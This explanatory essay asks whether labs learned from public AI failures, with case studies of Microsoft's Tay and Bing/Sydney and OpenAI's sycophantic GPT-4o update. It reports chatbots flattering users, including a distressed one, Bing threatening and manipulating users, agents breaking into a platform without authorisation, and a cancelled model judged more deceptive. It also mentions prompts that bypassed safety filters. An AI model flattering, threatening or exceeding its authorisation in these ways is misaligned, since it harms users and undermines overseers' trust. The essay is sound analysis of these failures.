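# Did public AI failures change how labs work, or did the failures recur?

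## What counts as a repeat failure, and how could an outsider tell that a lab learned?

A public model failure is misbehaviour by a released AI model or product that becomes widely known and draws a response from the company that made it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, in 2016, is a famous early case. Later cases include chatbots that flattered or insulted their users, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) that did things nobody had authorised. The company usually explains what went wrong and promises changes, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it made those changes or whether they worked.

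### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A chatbot generates its answers using a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights, rather than choosing from answers written in advance. Developers first train the network on text from across the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text, including a crank's pamphlet as readily as a medical textbook.

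Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage in detail. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models so that similar answers become more likely. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A reward signal can measure correctness, safety, or whether users liked the answer.

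The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a candid answer to someone with a poor business plan scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.78 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. A developer can therefore get flattery without asking for it, by adding a new signal based on user approval that dilutes the old ones.

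A deployed AI system adds two more layers to the trained model. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. The second is ordinary software, such as filters that block harmful text, memory of earlier conversations, and connections to search engines and other tools. ChatGPT is a system that combines these layers with several models, including GPT-5.

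Changes to the software and instructions around a model can alter a product's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt had limited the text between actions to 25 words. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

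### How a new version reaches users

OpenAI says that in spring 2025 it first ran a candidate version through offline tests, which are fixed collections of prompts with a way of scoring the answers. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what the company informally called "vibe checks", and safety tests covered matters such as misuse by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If the results looked good, it released the version to everyone.

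When a released version misbehaves, the quickest fix is to edit the system prompt, which needs no retraining. The more thorough fix is a rollback, in which the lab withdraws the update and returns to an earlier version. OpenAI's 2025 rollback took about a day.

This process can miss problems in several ways. Developers often test many small changes separately and then combine them, and the combination may behave in ways that none of the parts did. Also, only some tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result can stop the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress. A company that tests for a problem would therefore not necessarily stop a release over it, a distinction that readers of safety documents can easily miss.

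Labs must also decide what to do when the signals disagree. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimated that hundreds of signals are available before an OpenAI release. Its author, though sympathetic to the testers, wrote that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". A manager who sees good scores but has one uneasy colleague will be tempted to go with the scores.

### Symptom, cause and decision

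Software engineers have a standard document for recording failures, called a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large computer systems, defines it as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a recurrence. Google's engineers write postmortems for each other and avoid blaming individuals, on the theory that frightened people hide problems. Senior engineers review the drafts.

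In the AI cases, a postmortem is the responsible company's published account of what failed, why, and what it will change. Its readers include customers, regulators and possibly opposing lawyers, but nobody outside the company checks that the promised changes were made. Quality varies even within one episode. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second, longer post on its flattering update to a good outage postmortem, having called the first "relatively thin". But it is harder to tell whether flattery has been fixed than whether a crashed server is running again, because flattery comes in degrees and people can disagree about whether it has gone.

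People can disagree about what counts as a repeat failure. In a symptom recurrence, the same visible behaviour returns. In a cause recurrence, the same technical cause returns, whatever behaviour it produces. In a decision recurrence, the people in charge make the same error of judgement again.

An invented example shows how these differ. A supermarket's cooking assistant starts giving unsafely short roasting times for chicken. The engineers find that a reward signal based on customer ratings had favoured quick recipes. They also learn that two testers had complained, and that managers launched the assistant anyway because the A/B test looked good. The supermarket apologises and removes the signal from recipe training.

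Some months later the chicken times are wrong again, this time because a new search feature copies them from a joke website, so only the symptom has recurred. Then customers notice that the assistant badly underestimates what meals cost. The budgeting training still used the ratings signal, and people had given high ratings to cheap-looking dinners, so the same cause has produced a new symptom. Later, a voice feature reads one customer's shopping list to another. The fault is an ordinary software bug, but a tester had reported it before launch and managers had again relied on the A/B test instead. Only the decision error has recurred here, and it is arguably the most worrying of the three, since managers who overrule their testers will let through faults of every kind.

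The supermarket could truthfully say it had fixed the cause of the chicken problem, even as a journalist truthfully wrote that the problem was back. In much public argument about AI companies, one side is likewise talking about the cause and the other about the symptom. A symptom reveals little by itself. In the Claude Code episode, what users experienced as one decline had three unrelated causes.

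Outsiders can judge symptoms most easily, because they can use the product, but causes are harder to judge. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator of an agent's failure is likely to need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Most of that stays inside the company. Outsiders learn about decisions only when the company or someone who works there describes them. Even a fairly candid postmortem can explain some things much better than others. According to the essay *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, OpenAI gave good information about its decision to launch but much less about how the flattery had arisen. There is also no settled way to count repeat failures. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list as unresolved whether a failure that recurs is one incident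 or many.

### A ladder of responses

Company responses differ in how far they reach. The table runs from the least demanding to the most.

| Response | What it can affect | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The company's reputation | The statement itself |
| Patch to one product | The version now in use | Changed behaviour, release notes |
| New test | Later versions, if someone acts on the result | Scores in safety documents |
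| Rule that can stop a release | Every later release within its scope | A written policy, a delayed or cancelled launch |
| Change of incentives | What the company rewards, in its staff and in its training | Very little, apart from insiders' accounts, court documents and new laws |

A change counts as standing practice only if it applies to every later release. A patch doesn't qualify, however well it works, because the next model may be released without it.

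Hospitals have used this kind of ranking for longer. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a framework in which changes to systems, such as automation or a device that makes the wrong action impossible, work better than training and rules. The Minnesota Department of Health warns in a toolkit that the weaker measures, used alone, are unlikely to bring lasting improvement. Yet in *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2*, a study of 148 corrective actions after adverse events, the researchers rated 56.8% weak and 10.1% strong. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions and 73.3% of the strong ones. AI labs differ from hospitals, but a long list of completed action items is not good evidence that a lab learned unless outsiders know how strong those items are.

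A written stop rule is also weaker evidence that a lab learned than an occasion on which the lab gave something up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. However, an internal safety group only recommends what safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation, with a board committee overseeing the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. That September, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These decisions suggest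 more than a wish to look careful, since OpenAI could have done that while giving up less.

### What outsiders can see, and how it misleads

Company posts give the most detail on what caused a failure and what the company promised, but the company chooses what goes into them, and most failures never get a post. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied a public database of AI incidents and found that only 5.8% of the entries added since its editors began recording official responses had one. Companies are legally liable for misstatements in US securities filings, which ought to make the filings more reliable, but they rarely mention particular events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to such filings and found that the companies had reported 33 of them. Its sample also leaves out privately held developers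 such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

An outsider can look for a lab's test results in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Following one score from version to version is hard because these documents have no common layout. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 others, with some of the largest gaps in the reporting of deception and hallucination. A published score may also come from an earlier version than the one released, or from the best of several runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers disclose both the version tested and any unreported evaluations. Companies' commitments to share their evaluation results in future also vary, with scores from 0% to 77% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

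Even a complete list of precautions doesn't show whether they work. Of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed tests of how well their safeguards worked, and none described safeguards in a way that outsiders could reproduce.

Release notes help date a patch if the company mentions it. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update that made its model flatter users, and that its release notes said too little about the changes. Reporters with sources inside a lab can uncover overruled warnings and commercial pressure, which a postmortem is most likely to omit, but a source may have a grievance or know only part of the story. In court filings, a complaint contains one side's allegations. Internal emails attached to it are much better evidence, although that side's lawyer selected them.

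Independent tests come closest to a direct check on symptoms, because a researcher can put the same questions to successive versions. But tests run through the programming interface miss the consumer product's system prompt and memory, and a company can train its models to do well on a test it knows about. Tests can also be narrow. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared a security test called InjecAgent with 487 public records involving agents. The test's 1,054 cases covered three of the registry's twelve surfaces, or points of exposure, and every case involved an attacker. The registry also holds 92 safety failures with no attacker, so an agent could pass the whole test and still make mistakes of that kind, such as deleting the wrong folder.

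### Why a quiet record proves little

Two years without another scandal is weak evidence that a lab has kept its promise to reform. If a lab's failures reach the news at random, on average once every two years, the chance of a quiet two-year stretch is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, even without reform. The chance of six quiet years is only about 5%, but by then the lab will have replaced its models many times. The failures that a new test prevented would show whether the lab learned, but they are mostly invisible. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

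Models also improve for reasons unrelated to any scandal. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also listed alignment improvements at stages from the first training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Because so much changed at once, outsiders can't attribute the gain to a particular lesson. Similarly, when Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code from Claude Code, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not, so part of the improvement in review came from having a better model.

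Growing use can make a lab look worse than it is. If one conversation in a million goes wrong badly enough for someone to post about it, 100 million conversations a week lead to 100 posts. If the lab then halves the failure rate while use grows fourfold, the weekly total rises to 200.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Incident databases depend on media coverage, which favours large companies and English-speaking countries, so an obscure developer can repeat a mistake for years unnoticed. Famous failures also tend to be extreme, and extreme results are usually followed by milder ones even when nobody has changed anything. The version released after a notorious one will therefore probably look better whether or not the lab learned. But reporters and hobbyists look for the old fault in each new version of a notorious chatbot, and they find lapses that would pass without comment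 in an obscure product.

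## What did Microsoft change between Tay and the Bing chatbot?

Microsoft has released two chatbots that became notorious for abusive messages: Tay, on Twitter in March 2016, and the chat feature of its Bing search engine, in February 2023. Between the two releases, the company wrote principles and rules for responsible AI and set up an office to apply them. When Bing's chatbot started insulting people, journalists asked whether Microsoft had made the same mistake again. The answer depends largely on whether one compares the technology or the decision to launch it.

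### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to study conversation. They gave it the voice of a young American woman, and its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay's replies drew on its exchanges with the public, which made it appealing but also let people who fed it bigotry change what it posted to everyone else.

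Within hours, Tay was parroting users' racist remarks and then generating its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The account called feminism a "cancer" but also posted that it loved feminism, so it had no consistent character. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

A company spokesperson at first blamed a coordinated effort by users. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at the company's research division, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and he took responsibility for the oversight. His clearest promise was to keep Tay offline until Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. He didn't describe the vulnerability, so nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether a later bot shared it. A week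 later Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, then shut it down again after another burst of strange tweets.

Lee also explained why Microsoft had expected better. XiaoIce, a similar bot that the company released in China in 2014, had been a great success. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes young Chinese people who turned to it after losing a job or a partner, and who often told it they loved it. Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft wonder how such a bot would do in a very different culture. But its experience with friendly users in China gave Microsoft little evidence of how a bot would fare with hostile users on Twitter.

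### Zo and the rulebook

Tay's successor, Zo, came out in December 2016 on the messaging app Kik, where a bad reply reached one person instead of being public, as it was on Twitter. Microsoft also made Zo avoid politics and religion, but the block was crude. Reporters found that mentioning Jews or Muslims could shut down a friendly conversation, yet a BuzzFeed News reporter still got a reply that described the Quran as violent.

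Microsoft saw no danger in long conversations at the time. Zo held the company's record, a single chat of 1,229 turns that lasted almost ten hours. (A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it.)

The larger change was in the company's rules. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay a catalysing event and said the company had to solve these problems to avoid similar mistakes. In 2022 its Office of Responsible AI published a 27-page standard that, at least on paper, made applying the company's AI principles standing practice for all its products.

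Bing was an early and prominent test of the standard. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the preparations, but the company last updated the document in April 2023, after the trouble, so it's not always clear which measures came before the trouble. Testing began in late summer 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-4, the model underneath Bing. Experts from Microsoft and OpenAI tried to provoke harmful answers from the model without any safeguards, a kind of testing called red teaming. Other teams then red-teamed the Bing product itself.

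Microsoft also automated part of its testing for harmful content. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a second chatbot used them to play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of expert linguists. Staff refined these guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed well with human ones, then used its labels to measure how well Bing avoided harmful content.

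Microsoft also launched Bing more carefully. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, but Bing's first users had to join a waitlist and sign in, and filters screened both their prompts and the answers. Still, two weeks after launch Microsoft had already admitted more than a million people from 169 countries, according to its *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023).

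Despite this work, Microsoft seems to have focused on the wrong risks. The examples it gives of what it measured are harmful content, statements without support in the search results, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. None of these obviously covers a chatbot that tells a user to leave his wife. Commenters on the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected tweets by Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing. He wrote that his team had focused on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues, and that this line of attack was a surprise.

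### "Sydney"

Microsoft opened the preview on 7 February 2023. In the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and insisted that he wasn't happily married. Sydney was an internal codename that Bing's system prompt instructed the chatbot not to reveal.

Bing's replies to other users were hostile. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) recounts that the chatbot insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and ended up comparing him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien found this unsettling even though he knew that the program couldn't think or feel. Marvin von Hagen, who had published Bing's hidden instructions, asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet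 about the instructions, and called him a potential threat, adding, "my rules are more important than not harming you". Bing had no means of harming him, since it could only search the web and write text.

Microsoft's first explanation came about a week after launch in *The new Bing & Edge*, a cheerful post on what the company had learned so far. The post highlights a 71% "thumbs up" rate, which covered the AI-powered search answers and not the chats that were in the news. Microsoft did not mention threats or declarations of love in those chats, but wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers that weren't "in line with our designed tone".

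The post offers two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't run into it.

Two days later the company limited chats to 5 turns a session and 50 a day. In the announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that figure counts both sides of the conversation, 50 messages means about 25 questions, well past the point where Microsoft had reported trouble. A 1% share can also be many conversations, since 1% of a million is 10,000.

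Parakhin gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. A chatbot receives the conversation so far as one long text, with tags marking who wrote what. Bing's tags weren't working properly, so the model lost track of the speakers and continued the pattern. If the text so far was a quarrel, the most likely continuation was more quarreling. A user who was rude for several turns could even get the model to predict the user's next message and send it as Bing's reply.

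Engineers could fix this fault, and by early March they had changed the tagging. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, the new version helped the model distinguish between the user's words, text from web searches and its own earlier answers.

Meanwhile Microsoft raised the cap in small steps. Many users had complained that the short sessions made Bing useless, and within days the company allowed 6 turns a session and 60 a day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). Microsoft raised the limits to 10 and 120 on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*) and to 20 and 200 by the end of the month (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). They eventually reached 30 and 300.

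Within about six weeks of the cap, Microsoft was allowing sessions longer than the 15 questions at which it had first seen trouble. Users' irritation probably contributed to that. But Microsoft limited the damage, repaired a cause and then loosened the limit gradually, which is roughly what one would hope for and suggests that it trusted the repair.

The tagging fault may not fully explain Bing's behaviour. One commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* argued that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned GPT-4 on sample dialogues and skipped reinforcement learning based on people's judgements of the answers. The commenter later added that this had turned out to be right. It would help to explain why ChatGPT, from the same supplier, didn't misbehave in the same way. Bad tags could turn a conversation into a quarrel, and a model with so little post-training would have had little settled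 character to keep it out of one. Microsoft's posts on the affair discussed the length of chats but not the model's training.

### The warnings from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023) noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the thread showed all the misbehaviour that became famous three months later. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020.

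Nobody at Microsoft seems to have acted on the complaint. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered on the forum asked whether the complaint was about Bing. After the February scandal, Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

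Missing a forum thread is easier to excuse than ignoring a warning from the model's maker, because a thread is easy to overlook in a company of that size and looks more important in hindsight. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft before the launch that its early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. The Journal relied on people familiar with the companies' relationship, and its readers can't tell how strongly OpenAI worded the warning.

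In a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald also carried in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly to review new models before release. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

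A Microsoft spokesman denied this and said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which describes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. The *New Yorker* also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. It is still unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or to one of Microsoft's older models. Either way, Microsoft bypassed a review body that was supposed to catch this sort of problem.

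### Was it the same mistake?

The two chatbots' failures were only loosely similar. Tay posted slurs publicly on Twitter, while Bing sent threats and affectionate messages to individual users, who then published them.

Tay and Bing failed for different reasons. Tay learned from the public, so a group of hostile users could do lasting damage to how it behaved with everyone. Bing's trouble stayed within one conversation and went away when the user cleared it. Fixing Tay's learning would not have helped with Bing's tags. Both bots picked up the manner of whoever was talking to them, but almost any system that generates text to fit what came before does that to some degree, so it's too general to count as the same cause recurring.

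The charge is much fairer when applied to the decision to release. Both times Microsoft released a chatbot without knowing how it would respond to persistent provocation, and relied on the public to find out. It also defended the approach in similar words. Lee had written in 2016 that doing AI right meant trying it with many people, often in public. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in February 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". Scott told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab.

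This is partly true, because a million users will try things that no test team would think of. But the Indian test had apparently already turned up the behaviour, and Microsoft only had to read users' posts on its own support forum to find out.

Microsoft's decision to release Bing looks worse than its decision to release Tay in one respect, because it had at least two warnings about Bing, while there is no public record of anyone warning it about Tay. But it released Bing in stages, had a limit in place ten days after launch, and gave a usable account of at least one cause. Microsoft improved how it handled a failure more than how it decided to launch.

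### Sydney's afterlife

In February 2024, people circulated prompts that made Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, threaten users and encourage suicide. Some users said that Sydney was back. Microsoft replied that the people behind the prompts had deliberately bypassed its safety filters, and that nobody using the service as intended would see such answers.

The symptom had certainly returned, but a carefully written prompt could now produce in one step what had earlier taken a long conversation. Microsoft defended itself by blaming the users, much as it had in its first statement on Tay. That defence is weak because Microsoft had known since 2016 that some people will try to break any chatbot they are given.

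Publicity about Sydney may also have helped the failure recur in later models. One commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* predicted that articles and screenshots about Sydney would end up in the training data of later models, which could then imitate it. In August 2024 a user showed the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 producing a Sydney-style rant about Roose, which no repair at Microsoft could have prevented. Such a rant is not very surprising from a base model, and it doesn't mean that a finished assistant would do the same unprompted.

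### Why a chatbot's character drifts

Researchers have since studied what changes inside a model when its persona breaks down. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to recognisable traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed a way to find these directions. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, then instructed it to avoid the trait, and subtracted the second set of average activations from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it show more of the trait. Measuring the activations along this direction while the model was running gave some indication of what kind of answer it would produce.

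*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, is closer to the Sydney case. They had three openly available models play 275 characters and compared the models' activations. The main difference between the characters was how much each resembled the usual helpful assistant, with characters such as consultants at one end and ghosts and mystics at the other. The researchers then followed the models through long simulated conversations. Coding tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional, therapy-like talks and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from it. Roose had raised the last of these topics with Bing when he asked about its hidden "shadow self".

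The user's latest message predicted fairly well where a model would be on this scale, which suggests that length matters partly because long chats leave more room for the kind of talk that causes drift. If so, Microsoft's cap was a blunt remedy, since it cut off users asking about tax as well as those asking the chatbot about its secret desires. Lu and colleagues tried a narrower method that intervened only when the activations strayed too far from the assistant's normal range. This roughly halved harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's persona, with little or no loss of ability on standard tests.

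This suggests that post-training holds a model to its intended character only loosely, so the character can slip even after a lab fixes every tag. It doesn't prove what went wrong inside Bing in 2023, because the three models were smaller and had been through ordinary post-training, and another AI played the users. Long conversations remained a weak point well after Sydney, and in 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for users in distress could weaken in them.

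## Why did OpenAI release the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025?

Unlike Microsoft's managers, who overlooked a complaint about Sydney on a support forum, OpenAI's managers knew that some of their own testers had doubts about an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and they released it anyway. After the update, ChatGPT praised almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company then explained its decision to release the update in unusual detail, and reporters later reported much of what it had left out.

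### From rollout to postmortem

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name. The company began rolling out the new version on 24 April 2025 and had finished by the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

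Users noticed the flattery immediately. One mockingly asked whether a soggy cereal cafe was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's plan to sell "shit on a stick", which ChatGPT called genius and said was worth a $30,000 investment. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

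OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon Altman wrote that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day, according to Fortune. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published the full postmortem on Friday 2 May.

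### How training could produce the flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this effect was broad.

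OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer's total is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*, and the flattering answer's is 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.6*w* > 0.2, which happens when approval carries more than one third of the weight.

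| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose approval starts with 20% of the weight and two teams each propose a change that adds ten percentage points. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so each team's tests look fine. Together, the changes raise approval's weight to 40%, and the flattering answer scores higher. In a real model the threshold differs from one prompt to the next, so flattery would spread gradually across topics as the weight rose.

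Training can magnify a lead as small as 0.04. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training, which multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by *e*^(*βr*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the model originally flattered 20% of the time, a lead of 0.04 raises that to about 27% when *β* is 10 and to about 65% when *β* is 50.

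Shapira and colleagues also checked how often reward models, the programs that score answers in training, favour flattery. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the company's own reward signals, but reward models evidently often favour agreement.

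The bias toward flattery comes at least partly from human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Other things being equal, the raters tended to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, though they also tended to prefer a truthful one.

When a ChatGPT user rates an answer, they usually also wrote the question, so someone with a mistaken belief may be grading the answer that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more flattery than ratings from independent people, but they haven't tested this.

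Meta had a related problem with the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when saying thanks or goodnight, so the predictor learned to favour pleasantries. It also undervalued clarifying questions, because people saved their thumbs-up for the final answer. The team concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate training examples.

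The thumbs signal probably strengthened an existing tendency. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to release. Every base model already deferred to claims in the user's prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. These results fit OpenAI's account that one signal had restrained sycophancy until others diluted it, although the tests covered factual answers and not the gushing praise seen in the April update.

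### Why the A/B test was a poor check

OpenAI's A/B test compared thumbs ratings, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company had also trained the new version on thumbs ratings, so a good result suggested that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether winning more approval was good for users.

In the illustrative example, switching from the frank answer to the flattering one raises approval from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the primary score from 0.8 to 0.6. An A/B test that measures only approval would show a large improvement. Enrolling more users would make the approval estimate more precise but still wouldn't show the drop in the primary score.

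Such a trial can still catch failures that users dislike, such as broken formatting or needless refusals. It can also catch training that has gone too far, if it measures something other than the training score. Meta's version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons judged by a reward model trained on user traffic, but in a seven-day trial with real users, Meta's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then treated unusually high win rates as a warning and kept later versions below 65%. But engagement is a poor measure of candour, because people may spend longer with a chatbot that flatters them.

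A test for flattery needs a score that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. Sharma and colleagues had published such a test 18 months before the update. They asked a chatbot to comment on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution twice, saying once that the user had written it and once that the user hadn't. More praise when the user claimed to be the author was a sign of sycophancy. OpenAI could have run a similar test on the update before release, without any user feedback.

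### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The offline test results, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a chatbot that harmed a well-meaning person by agreeing with them could pass every test.

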